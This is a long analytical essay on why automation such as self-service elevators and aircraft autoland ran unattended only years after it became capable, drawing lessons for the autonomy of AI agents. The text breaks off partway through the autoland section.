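# Automation that worked long before it was allowed to run unattended: historical cases and what they imply for AI agents

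## How to tell a delay in permission from a delay in capability

A task rarely passes from a person to a machine in one step. Engineers first show that a machine can do the job, others spend years making it dependable, and for some time after that an operator, a driver or a doctor usually stays beside it. In elevators, aircraft, railways, stock exchanges and hospitals, machines appeared ready years or decades before anyone let them run without a person in charge, and in some of these fields the person is still there. What decides how soon a machine that can do a job does it alone?

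The question now matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools, with varying amounts of human approval. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy a model can handle and the autonomy it exercises in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether gaps between what AI can do and what organizations deploy will close quickly or persist. Past machines can offer guidance only if it is clear what "can do" meant in each case, because much of the apparent delay may be time in which the machine was not yet good enough.

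### Where to start the clock

Popular accounts tend to measure the delay from the machine's first appearance. Changing Lanes, a newsletter about automated vehicles, remarks that everyone who discusses them eventually brings up the elevator. In the usual story, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) told it, a driverless elevator existed in 1900, riders hated it, and New York still had enough operators in 1945 for their strike to bring the city to a halt. Counting from 1900 gives a delay of at least 45 years, which the story leads readers to blame on nervous passengers.

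Scholars have also sometimes measured the delay from the date of invention. *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, cites a 1975 analysis by Mensch of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, which found that an invention was typically introduced as an innovation fifteen to forty years later. Gaps of decades are therefore ordinary, and can occur even when no regulator, union or frightened customer is involved.

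A first demonstration establishes only that somebody made a technology work, usually under conditions the demonstrator picked. The technology may still not be capable of regular use, mainly because new technologies typically arrive "in a very primitive condition", as the economic historian Rosenberg writes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and was notoriously unreliable because its 18,000 vacuum tubes all had to work at once. Thomas Watson Sr., then president of IBM, saw little demand for computers, and Rosenberg thinks he was not necessarily far wrong about the computer as it stood just after the war. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable engineers would make it. Some inventions also need a second invention before they are useful for a given job. The laser was no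 use for telephone calls until engineers could combine it with optical fiber.

Three later dates matter more. The capability date is when the machine could first do the whole job at least as safely as a person, under the conditions in which people normally do it. The permission date is when a regulator, owner or labor agreement first allowed the machine to do the job without a person in charge. The use date is when unattended operation became the usual way to do the job. The lag is the time from the capability date to the use date.

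Take an invented example, a crane that unloads container ships. Its makers demonstrate it in year 0, on a calm day with identical containers. By year 20 it copes with wind, rain and badly stacked loads, and causes no more accidents than human crane operators do. The port authority allows it to work without an operator in year 23, and by year 30 most ports run it that way. There are two ways to count the delay:

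Loose count = use date − first demonstration = 30 − 0 = 30 years

Strict count = use date − capability date = 30 − 20 = 10 years

The lag is the strict count of ten years, and it has two parts. For the first three years (20 to 23), the crane was good enough to run alone but the port authority had not yet allowed it. For the next seven (23 to 30), ports were free to do without operators but mostly kept them. The other twenty years of the loose count were a delay in capability, so the port authority was responsible for only three of the thirty years.

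### Fixing the capability date

The strict count is only as accurate as the capability date, which is much the hardest of the three dates to establish because it has to be inferred, whereas permission usually leaves a document. Suppose an investigator finds that the invented crane kept dropping containers in high winds until year 26. The lag then shrinks from ten years to four, and the port authority, which had seemed to act three years late, turns out to have acted three years too early. In real industries, a standby operator also catches some of the machine's mistakes, so the accident record reflects their combined performance and is rather weak evidence of how the machine would perform alone.

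Each part of the definition can move the date by years. Loose accounts most often skip "the whole job", which matters for telephone switching. Mechanical switching dates from March 1889. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and finished converting its network in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the early part of that delay to the position of the human operators, who by the 1920s made up over half of AT&T's workforce. AT&T had arranged its equipment, prices, accounting, billing and customer relations around them, so a machine that connected calls replaced only part of what the company relied on them for. AT&T had to adapt both the technology and the business before the two worked together, and it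 would be odd to put the capability date before that work was well under way.

"The conditions in which people normally do it" rules out laboratory results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that health-care AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training before it is widely used. Accuracy in a research setting is closer to year 0 of the crane than to year 20, so some of that time may be spent finding out whether the accuracy holds up in an ordinary hospital, rather than on bureaucracy.

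An average success rate is not enough to show that a system works "at least as safely." In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to split reliability into four properties: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it withstands disturbances, whether its failures are foreseeable, and how much harm they do. They measure the first by running an agent repeatedly on the same task and scoring the task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. A task the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0.

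Two agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time can score very differently on this measure. One always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and fails the other two, so it scores 1. Its owner can hand over the eight tasks and keep the two. The other has an 80 percent chance on every task, so it scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and its owner can't safely leave any task to it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases. A capability date based on accuracy scores would therefore be too early.

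For the most dangerous jobs, no trial can establish when a machine became safe enough to run unattended. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in T hours would be e^(−T/1,000,000,000), which falls to 5 percent only when T reaches about three billion hours. Nobody can run a test that long before granting permission. Engineers have to argue from the design, working out how each part might fail and what would happen next. Reasonable people can disagree about when that argument became good enough, so for some machines the capability date can only be given as a range.

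### Attended and unattended

Much confusion comes from machines that do all the visible work while a person watches. In attended operation, the machine does the work while a person stays in place to supervise and take over. In unattended operation, nobody whose job is to run the machine or take over is present or standing by. A machine can spend decades in attended operation, and most of the argument over delay is about the move to unattended operation.

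Railways have an official scale of automation, the Grade of Automation (GoA). *Goal-setting Principles*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, lists the grades from GoA 0, where a driver proceeds on sight, through non-automated and semi-automated operation to GoA 3, "driverless", and GoA 4, "unattended". A driverless train at GoA 3 still has a member of staff aboard who helps operate it, while a GoA 4 train needs no staff aboard.

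The Community of Metros' *Research* on unattended train operation found that some metros put attendants on trains even on lines built for GoA 4, which don't need them. A list of GoA 4 lines would therefore count those metros as unattended even though their trains carry staff.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar distinction, treating autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its tasks are simple and well defined.

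*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a procedure for use inside ExxonMobil. It compares an agent to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still has to ask first. Reviewers grade what the agent can do on a five-step scale, and the grade limits how much freedom they may give it. They then judge whether the risk at a given level of freedom is acceptable, partly by considering whether anyone could undo the agent's mistakes. At the third of five levels of freedom, a person supervises, and the agent's actions need either approval or some way to reverse or contain them. At the fourth, people set goals and limits in advance and approve no individual step, but they remain available for exceptions. Whether that counts as unattended depends on whether handling the exceptions is somebody's job. Only the fifth level clearly counts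 as unattended, because the agent acts within policies that people set beforehand and nobody intervenes.

Buyers may put off using a machine even after it is permitted. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, points out that a buyer usually chooses between adopting a technology now and deciding later, and rarely between adopting and rejecting it. Waiting has value because the buyer pays for equipment and training at the start and cannot get most of that money back, while the benefits are gradual and uncertain. The old method may also improve under pressure from the new one, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century. In the crane example, ports may have waited seven years after permission because they kept expecting a better crane the following year, rather than because of fear or obstruction.

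### Six explanations and what would count as evidence

When a lag remains after a strict count, six explanations come up again and again. Each would leave its own kind of trace.

- Public trust: customers who are free to choose avoid the unattended machine, or pay extra for the attended one, even though its safety record is as good as a person's.
- Safety rules: an owner asks to remove the person, and a regulator refuses or a written rule forbids it, at a time when the evidence already shows the machine to be safe enough.
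- Labor agreements: a contract, or a law that a union won, fixes how many people must be present, and the number falls when the agreement changes although the machine has not.
- Liability and payment: owners hold back because they would pay for the machine's errors, or because insurers pay only for work done by a person, and use rises once those terms change.
- The interests of whoever owns the decision: the people who choose would lose income, status or control, or would spend more than they saved, while organizations whose decision-makers stand to gain adopt the same machine sooner.
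- A missing part of the capability: trials or accidents expose something the machine cannot do, such as handling an emergency, and unattended use follows soon after engineers supply it.

The list overlaps with one from Narayanan, a co-author of the reliability study. He names reliability, safety, changes to organizations, and laws and norms among the limits on how fast AI spreads, and he expects its transformative effects to take decades. His list covers the whole path from invention to widespread use, so it does not separate out the limits that still apply once a machine is good enough.

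Feigenbaum and Gross choose among explanations by listing the reasons a firm might be slow to automate and eliminating those that AT&T's circumstances exclude. AT&T was enormous, had access to capital and knew the technology well. It also made its own equipment, so no outside supplier could exploit its dependence. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work but were too short to explain a delay of decades. Regulators capped AT&T's return on capital, which might have weakened its interest in saving money, but Feigenbaum and Gross argue that in practice the arrangement encouraged this kind of capital spending. They attribute the delay to the two remaining factors. Switching was entangled with the rest of the business, which delayed the start, and cost delayed the finish. Automatic switching paid off much less in small markets than in large ones, so many small exchanges had to wait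 until the equipment improved or the local market grew. This method can miss causes that weren't on the original list, and Feigenbaum and Gross allow that other factors may have contributed. In terms of the six explanations, the entanglement looks mostly like a missing part of the capability, and the cost belongs with the interests of the owner.

Comparing places or periods can also help distinguish the two kinds of delay. If the same machine runs alone in one city and under supervision in another with similar conditions, its abilities are unlikely to explain the difference. If attendants disappear the year after a contract expires, the contract was probably keeping them there. But a rule that lapses without any effect could still have been a real barrier, because another obstacle may have remained.

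The hardest cases to classify are those where a safety rule may reflect a real gap in capability. A regulator who requires a driver may be clinging to habit, or may know of a failure that the manufacturer does not want to discuss. The text of the rule will look the same either way, so it helps to examine the reason the regulator gave at the time and what happened in places without such a rule.

These tests apply to eight cases: elevators, automatic landing of aircraft, driverless metros, mainline trains, the size of train crews, trading floors, a sedation machine called Sedasys, and AI that reads medical images. The decision-makers differed widely across these cases and included building owners, aviation authorities, railways and their unions, members of exchanges, and hospitals. Records of approvals, contracts and strikes make it possible to date permission and use with some confidence.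 All eight cases were chosen because permission or use seemed to lag behind capability, so they cannot show how often such delays occur.

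## Elevators without operators, 1886 to the 1970s

By 1900 the Otis Elevator Company was selling an electric elevator that a passenger could operate alone by pressing a button. Otis built it for private houses, where traffic was light, and it could not have moved the morning crowd in an office tower. Engineers took about fifty years to build one that could. The popular story that nervous riders held back the driverless elevator of 1900 overlooks this limit.

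### The push-button elevator of 1900

The first push-button elevators still needed somebody to drive them. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, begins with a patent that the Boston engineer John H. Clark obtained in 1886. Clark put two buttons in the car, one for up and one for down. The car moved while someone held a button and stopped wherever that person let go. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., applied to patent a system with a button for each floor, which the passenger pressed once, and a call button at every landing. A switch under the car's floor disabled the landing buttons as soon as a passenger stepped in, so nobody outside could call the car away. As a result, the car could serve only one passenger or group at a time.

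John Ihlder, a former ship's captain who became an engineer at Otis, devised a reliable way to stop elevators at the right floor. His "floor controller" of 1897 was a drum with a spiral metal strip, and a chain from the motor turned the drum as the car moved. Each position of the drum matched a position of the car, so the controller could slow the car as it approached the chosen floor and stop it there. An open door broke the electric circuit, so the car would not move until somebody closed the door. A stop button let passengers halt the car anywhere and choose a floor again.

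A ride on one of these elevators took eight steps. The passenger pressed a button to call the car, opened the doors, got in, closed the doors, pressed the button for a floor, opened the doors on arrival, got out, and closed the doors. As Gray explains, the car reliably stopped level with the floor only at fairly low speeds, and it did not respond to other calls until the ride was over. If the passenger forgot to close the doors on leaving, the car was stuck there. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer who patented a system for private houses in 1895, planned a notice at each landing to warn people that the elevator would not work unless all the landing doors were closed. Arrows would show which floor had the open door.

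Private houses and small apartment buildings adopted the push-button elevator without an operator and without a long delay. In 1902 a committee of the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia body that promoted engineering, tested a working Otis machine with every combination of button presses its members thought likely, then recommended a medal for the inventors. The committee, quoted in Elevator World, said the job was difficult because a machine for unskilled riders, with nobody nearby to correct their mistakes, has to handle every combination by itself, whereas an attendant can use discretion. Otis claimed that a child could operate the car safely, and printed a drawing of a small girl on tiptoe reaching for a button.

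### What an office building needed

The same machine could not handle a rush of office tenants because it answered one call at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that each ride takes one minute. The car can then serve 60 calls an hour, most of them for a single passenger. An operator who fills the car with ten people and takes three minutes for the round trip carries 200 people an hour. The push-button car would be too slow for a tower whose tenants all arrive within the same half hour, even if they trusted it.

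Two inventions of the 1920s narrowed the gap. Micro-leveling, which moved the car slowly over the last few inches, allowed fast elevators to stop exactly at the floor. Collective control, which David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson of Otis worked out by 1925, allowed a car to store many calls and answer them in the order it reached the floors. A car taking a passenger down from the eighth floor would stop on the way for people who had pressed the down button on the fifth and third. Several cars could also share the work. One handled light traffic, others joined as demand rose, and only one stopped for each call.

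Otis designed versions of this system with and without an operator. In the version for large buildings, the operator pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car. Elevator World takes the many switches on the operator's panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from big, fast elevators. Some of those switches did things nobody had yet automated properly. One let the operator pass waiting passengers when the car was full. Another, behind glass, let the car run with its doors open, for example in a fire. The version without an operator had only the floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch, so a full car would have kept stopping for people who could not get in.

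In cars with an operator, power doors opened by themselves on arrival and closed when the operator moved a lever. In the operatorless version, passengers still opened the doors by hand, although power doors were on the market. Otis gave no reason, but Gray suggests that the power doors of the time may not have been safe without an operator watching them.

Some busy buildings used dual control, in which a switch changed the car between operator and push-button modes. An operator ran the car during the morning, noon and evening rushes, and passengers pressed the buttons for the rest of the day. This arrangement makes sense if push-button cars could not handle crowds. It is hard to explain if operators kept their jobs because riders feared driverless cars, since those riders would presumably have been just as afraid outside the rush.

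Nichols, an Otis engineer, dates automatic doors to 1948 in *The Evolution of Elevators*, and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, at the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. He must mean the first in a busy office building, since houses had used such elevators for half a century. The system was Otis's Autotronic, which managed all the cars as a group. A New Orleans office building opened with four Autotronic cars that October. When one car left the ground floor, another started down from the top to replace it, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *The Autotronic Elevator* (2011). Otis installed a similar system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, with a controller that favored up trips in the morning and down trips at quitting time. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that self-service was now practical in busy office buildings for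 the first time. The claim was advertising, but it also amounted to an admission that the self-service elevators Otis had sold before were not practical in such buildings.

Even then, Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, argued in a May 1950 patent application that operatorless cars were not practical in offices with heavy traffic. He wanted to put a television camera in each car and have operators run the elevators from a console on the ground floor. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* also describes two inventions by Charles Lerch, who had left Otis to start his own company. One was a light that warned people on the landing when passengers were about to get out, because the two groups kept colliding in the doorway. The other was a floor of sprung panels that measured how much of the car was occupied, so that a full car would skip its remaining calls.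 Weight sensors already let cars do this, but Lerch considered the sensors unreliable because passengers' weights vary so much.

Lerch was selling a remedy, so he had an interest in making the problem sound serious. Still, in 1953 he was trying to reproduce something operators in 1925 had done with a single switch. The earliest reasonable capability date for busy offices is therefore 1950, and it could be some years later. Nichols dates "full automatic control" to 1962.

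There is little safety evidence for any of these dates. Lerch called automatic elevators substantially safer than manual ones because they did not depend on human judgment, but he gave no accident figures. Operators certainly made mistakes. Gray described passengers who jumped for a departing car, fell across the threshold, and were still lying there when it was too late for the operator to stop.

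### What an owner could save

In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building owners and managers what operators cost them. Two elevators running day and night generally needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year in all. The owner's sum was simple:

$4,000 ÷ 4 operators = $1,000 per operator per year

$4,000 ÷ 2 elevators = $2,000 per elevator per year

$4,000 × 5 years = $20,000

The last line is the most an owner could spend on making both elevators self-service and still recover the money within five years, ignoring interest and repairs. Morgan was talking about apartment houses, where the self-service elevators of 1927 already worked well enough. He could offer no such saving in an office tower, although dual control let an owner cut the operators' hours.

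After 1950, the financial case for automation was strong in new buildings. Otis said its system in Evanston cost only 2½ percent more to install than cars with operators. For a hypothetical $100,000 installation, the extra $2,500 equals two and a half years of one operator's pay at 1927 wages. Even at those wages, an owner who dismissed several operators would recover it within a year.

Converting an old building was much more expensive. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a news item from that November, describes the plan for the Empire State Building, which employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators. The management was about to install 58 automatic elevators for $2 million, or roughly $34,500 each. It expected to dismiss 65 operators and recover the cost within five years, which implies a saving of at least $400,000 a year, or about $6,150 for each operator dismissed.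 The return was attractive, but the work started thirteen years after the Dallas installation. Owners of older towers already had working elevators, and some could reasonably wait until the machinery needed replacing.

### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, New York's building workers walked out at the morning rush. They and the owners had been arguing over whether to accept a contract recommended by a panel of the War Labor Board, the wartime agency for labor disputes. *Liftmen Strike* (1945), a wire report in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, put the first day's strikers at 11,000 in 975 Manhattan office buildings. By the second day the strike had reached 2,000 business buildings, and the paper's next report, *Commercial Life Paralysed* (1945), estimated that 250,000 clothing workers were idle. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides into a truce and arbitration, and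 the arbitrator's terms favored the strikers.

*Working Class New York*, by the labor historian Joshua Freeman, gives totals for the whole strike. About 15,000 people took part, including doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators, and more than 1.5 million other workers stayed home or milled around in the streets. Federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day, and the economy lost an estimated $100 million. Henn's radio story, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, gives the $100 million as lost taxes. At $8 million a day, a six-day strike would have reduced tax collections by about $48 million, so the larger figure must refer to the economy as a whole.

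The number of idle workers also overstates how much the city depended on its elevator operators. Freeman explains that a quarter of a million garment and fur workers stayed out because their unions respected picket lines. Many of them might have stayed out even if the elevators had been automatic and only the porters and doormen had struck.

Henn says that building owners demanded a change after the strike and that the industry then set out to win over the public. The timing fits, since the first Autotronic cars ran five years later, and the strike may well have made Otis and its customers keener on operatorless elevators. It is much less convincing as the cause, because Otis had applied for patents on the main control system twenty years earlier. Owners also had earlier warnings. The union, now 32BJ SEIU, struck in 1934 and 1936, according to its *Our History*. In July 1943, a sudden walkout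 by 250 operators and mechanics stopped all 195 elevators at Rockefeller Center, according to a newspaper report preserved in Pessimists Archive's *Thousands Walk as Strike Ties Up All Rockefeller Center Elevators*. But no owner in 1943 could buy an operatorless system that would handle Rockefeller Center's evening rush.

Geography also counts against the strike as the cause. The early installations were in Dallas and New Orleans rather than New York, and by 1953 manufacturers were naming Chicago as the leading city for automatic elevators in offices. New York's owners had obtained a ten-year peace agreement from the union, which made another strike less of a threat. The employers' response that historians have documented was political. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, argues that employers reacted to the solidarity of 1945 and 1946 by securing the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted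 sympathy strikes and mass picketing. The strike probably made automatic elevators more attractive to owners, since they would protect against stoppages as well as save wages, but the cars became available when the doors and the group control were ready.

### Recorded voices and operators on standby

Riders were nervous about driverless elevators, although most of the evidence comes from the 1950s. Gray told Henn that people stepped into the cars, looked for the operator and walked out, and the radio story dates this to 1900. Gray's written account, Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, places the passengers who struggled with self-service in the 1950s, when many office workers encountered it. Henn also dates the advertisements showing children at the buttons to after the strike, but Otis's advertisement with a small girl on tiptoe dates from 1902.

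Westinghouse, Otis's main rival, introduced its "Phantom Voice" in the summer of 1954 in the National Distillers Building in New York, where one of the ten automatic elevators played taped messages through a loudspeaker. The messages included a request to press a button for a floor and instructions for resetting the emergency button if a passenger pushed it by accident. When a reporter from *The New Yorker* put a hand against the rubber edge of a closing door, the system played a request to release the door. Otis followed in June 1955 with "Elevoice", which stored its messages on a magnetic drum that turned once every three seconds. One Westinghouse message, "Be calm; a protective device is now in operation", was plainly meant to reassure. Most of the others were instructions, since riders now had to do small tasks that operators had done for them.

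The same *New Yorker* article contains the clearest evidence of a delay caused by lack of trust. Most elevators going into New York's big new office and apartment buildings in 1954 were automatic, and their manufacturers considered them ready to run alone. Operators were still going to run them until the owners judged that tenants were brave enough to push the buttons themselves. The article predicted that the voices would fall silent once the operators had gone. It expressed little regret about losing the operators, and said that a recording at least would not tell jokes or sell sweepstakes tickets. *The American Architect* had made a similar complaint in 1926, when it recommended automatic elevators for apartment houses because they never loafed in the hallway or forgot to stop at a floor.

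Door design may have helped as much as the voices. By 1960 Otis was advertising doors in Hong Kong that detected passengers electronically and reversed before touching them (Otis, 1960), whereas the reporter in 1954 had needed to press on the door's edge. Riders had good reason to be wary of doors that closed by themselves, and better doors would have reassured them even if their attitude to machines had not changed.

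### The union and the rent administrator

Elevator operators' unions recognized the threat of automation, even if some of their members did not. In December 1952, operators in Philadelphia told a reporter that automatic elevators were many years away and that they worried more about riders who pressed the wrong button. A few months later, Chicago's Local 65, which had 4,000 operators and starters, began a campaign against automatic elevators, according to a 1953 newspaper article reproduced in Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*. Its president, Martin Dwyer, told tenants that automatic elevators would not lower their rent, and that operators, some of whom carried badges and had police powers, could have prevented robberies and even murders in apartment buildings.

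Dwyer had a stake in the argument, but the fear of crime outlasted his campaign. In 1963 some young women in New York refused to enter an empty automatic elevator and waited until half a dozen other people were inside. No police figures showed that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular, but some new buildings installed television cameras in the cars and had a doorman watch the screens.

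In New York's rent-controlled apartment buildings, landlords who wanted to replace operators with self-service needed the consent of the state's rent administrator, who could act on concerns like these by attaching conditions. Justice Thomas Aurelio ruled on one of the administrator's orders in *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (1957). The building, on Park Avenue, had 20 stories, 111 apartments and about 250 residents. The administrator had allowed the conversion on ten conditions, and the landlord challenged two of them. One required a lobby attendant in addition to the doorman. The other required an indicator on every floor to show where the elevators were, at a cost of almost $4,000.

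Aurelio upheld the requirement for an attendant but struck down the one for indicators. He reasoned that tenants had never had indicators, so the conversion had not taken them away. It had taken away other services, because the operators and the lobby man had also watched the lobby, announced guests, answered the switchboard, sorted mail and carried luggage. The administrator accepted that a machine could replace the driving but made the landlord pay somebody to do the other work. The work of the telephone operators whom Feigenbaum and Gross studied was tied to the rest of the business in much the same way.

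The ruling reduced landlords' savings, because an owner who dismissed operators and then had to hire a lobby attendant saved only part of the operators' wages. It probably slowed conversions in rent-controlled buildings like this one, but conditional approval was a much weaker obstacle than refusal. The conditions might well have been lighter in a building with fewer staff or poorer tenants, since Aurelio noted that how essential a doorman was could vary with the building and the times.

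### How fast the operators disappeared

Thomas Shortman, president of the Building Service Employees International Union, said in November 1963 that the number of elevator men in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, a loss of about 9 percent a year. *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, Freeman's later chapter in the same book, gives a slower decline of about 4 percent a year, from over 24,000 in 1950 to 11,000 in 1970. Both cannot be right if they count the same people, because Shortman's total for 1963 is already lower than Freeman's for 1970. They may define operators differently, and a union president had some reason to stress the loss.

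Both agree that more than half the operators of 1950 were gone within twenty years. Freeman records that the union won termination pay, pensions and retraining for some of them but could not stop the cuts. Shortman expected the elevator man to be "a thing of the past" within a decade, which was somewhat too early if Freeman's 11,000 is accurate. The job eventually almost disappeared. The economist James Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those of 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation, according to Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*. In 2015, Henn said that about twenty operators were left in New York.

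These figures suggest a use date between 1963 and 1970 for New York, the city with the best records. They count people rather than elevators, and an operator might lose a job because a building closed, so the range is approximate. Starting from the house elevator of 1900, as the popular story does, and from the Dallas installation of 1950, the two counts are:

Loose count = 1963 to 1970 − 1900 = 63 to 70 years

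Strict count = 1963 to 1970 − 1950 = 13 to 20 years

The strict count is for busy office buildings, and it would be shorter if the crowding that worried Lerch did make the cars of 1950 inadequate. Nervous tenants explain some of those years, and the cost of converting old towers probably explains more. The delay is harder to justify in apartment houses, where passenger-operated collective control was on sale by 1926. If they dropped their operators at about the same time as the offices, their strict count is 37 to 44 years. Low wages and the operators' other duties were two reasons, and a third may be that few new buildings went up during the Depression and the war. New Orleans, for example, had almost no commercial office construction in the two decades before 1950.

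## Automatic landing of aircraft, and why pilots still land most flights

Airliners have been able to land themselves in thick fog, with passengers aboard, since about 1970. Pilots still land most flights by hand, and airliners carry at least two of them. Automatic landing (autoland) replaced nobody, unlike the self-service elevator. Airlines bought it to keep flying in bad weather, and its safety case relied on a crew being present.

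### How an automatic landing works

Most automatic landings use the instrument landing system, or ILS, which sends two radio beams from the ground. The localizer, an antenna beyond the far end of the runway, marks the runway's centerline. The glideslope, an antenna beside the runway about 1,000 feet past its near end, marks a descent path of about three degrees. A receiver measures how far the aircraft has strayed from each beam, the autopilot steers it back, and an automatic throttle holds its speed.

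The glideslope is unreliable close to the ground, and an aircraft that followed it all the way would hit the runway hard. The last few seconds therefore depend on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. McManus (1970), in *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*, describes the sequence that British researchers had worked out. The autopilot follows the glideslope down to between 100 and 150 feet and then holds the aircraft's attitude constant until about 50 feet. There it begins the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent while the throttles close at a steady rate. Throughout the flare it keeps the rate of descent, in feet per second, at one-fifth of the height in feet:

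Rate of descent at 50 feet = 50 ÷ 5 = 10 feet per second

Rate of descent at 10 feet = 10 ÷ 5 = 2 feet per second

Height t seconds after the flare begins = 50 × e^(−t/5) feet

The aircraft takes about eight seconds to sink from 50 feet to 10. Since the descent curve never quite reaches zero height, designers have to aim it slightly below the runway surface, or the aircraft would float above it. In a crosswind an aircraft flies with its nose pointing partly into the wind, so the autopilot also has to line it up with the runway just before touchdown. After touchdown, some systems follow the localizer along the runway, steering with the rudder until the aircraft is too slow for the rudder to work.

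Regulators sort approaches by how low a crew may descend before it must see the runway or its lights.

- Category I: the crew must see them by 200 feet.
- Category II: the crew must see them by 100 feet.
- Category III: the limit is below 100 feet, or there is none, and the pilot may see little or nothing of the runway before touchdown. Regulators traditionally split this category into IIIA, IIIB and IIIC, the last meaning no visibility at all.

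The aircraft, the runway and the crew must all qualify for the category, so a Category III aircraft cannot land in dense fog on a runway with only Category I equipment.

At these heights, how a landing system responds to a fault matters as much as its accuracy. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* distinguishes two kinds of system. A fail-passive system disconnects after a fault and leaves the aircraft in trim, so that it does not lurch, and the pilot must then land or climb away. A fail-operational system must still align the aircraft, flare and touch down within the safe limits after any single fault. Driverless metros also need to be fail-operational, since they carry nobody who could take over.

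The safety case for even a fail-operational autoland system assumes that a pilot is attending it. The FAA wants the chance of losing the whole system below 200 feet to be extremely remote, but it also makes the manufacturer demonstrate that, if that happened, the pilot could disconnect the autopilot and either land or climb away.

### Which landing came first

Several landings could be called the first automatic one, mostly because "automatic landing" has meant different things. The earliest known success was on 23 August 1937, when two US Army captains, Carl Crane and George Holloman, took off from Wright Field in Ohio with an engineer, Raymond Stout. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Autolanding*, their slow Fokker transport picked up signals from five radio beacons around a nearby field, then descended and landed without help from the crew. Crane and Holloman won a trophy,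 but the Army did not take the idea further.

Britain had a stronger reason to persist, because its airports were often foggy. The government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946. Its staff did not expect quick results. *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945) called the work "a long term attack" that would not change the facilities available in the next few years. *The development of Automatic Landing* (Easson, 2011), a memoir by an engineer who flew on many of the tests, describes much of what followed. A wartime research unit had already landed a Boeing 247 automatically early in 1945, reportedly in complete darkness, but the aircraft flew down the beam onto the ground with no flare. BLEU demonstrated the entire system, including the automatic throttle, in a small Devon transport on 3 July 1950. Easson thinks the system in use today is basically the same.

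The Devon is the best candidate for the first complete automatic landing, but the system was not yet ready for passenger flights in fog. The ILS of 1950 was too inaccurate near the ground, so BLEU laid magnetic cables along the runway for the aircraft to follow. Few airports had room for them. The unit also had other priorities until 1954, when the Royal Air Force asked for automatic landing on its nuclear bombers. By October 1958 BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings, and in 1961 the Vulcan bomber became the first aircraft to have the system accepted for service. New ILS antennas made the cables unnecessary at about the same time.

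The French were developing automatic landing at the same time, on the Caravelle, a twin-engined airliner. Airways magazine dates its first automatic landing to 29 September 1962, at Toulouse, under the test pilot André Turcat. The magazine also credits a United Airlines Caravelle with the first completely computer-controlled landing in the United States, at Washington's Dulles airport in 1964. That can only be true in a narrow sense, since Crane had landed automatically in Ohio 27 years earlier.

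On 10 June 1965, a British European Airways (BEA) Trident carrying passengers from Paris to London Heathrow landed using its automatic flare. The landing was only partly automatic, since the autopilot controlled the aircraft's pitch while a pilot kept it straight, but popular accounts call it the first automatic landing in airline service. According to another story, a BEA captain landed at Heathrow in November 1964 with visibility of 40 meters. If he did, it must have been a trial, because BEA did not use even the automatic flare with passengers until seven months later.

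A Caravelle flown by the French airline Air Inter made the first landing with passengers in real Category III weather on 9 January 1969. According to Easson, the Trident had received its Category II certificate a few months before the Caravelle received its Category III certificate. The Trident was approved for Category IIIA in 1972 and for IIIB in 1975.

The delay before routine approval in fog was therefore more than thirty years counting from 1937, and about twenty counting from the Devon. Very little of it was a lag in the strict sense. In 1959 Charnley, BLEU's superintendent, reported in *Blind Landing* that the system landed much more precisely than pilots did. The system he described was accurate enough, but it had a single channel, so one component failing at the wrong moment could have killed everyone on board.

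### One fatal accident in ten million landings

Britain's Air Registration Board, which then certified aircraft, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. Lumsden, in *Autoland Development for the VC10*, confirms the figure. He worked at BLEU from 1966 to 1974. In the usual account of where the number came from, pilots at the time had roughly one fatal landing accident per million landings, and the Board wanted the machine to be ten times safer:

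(1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ 10 = 1 ÷ 10,000,000

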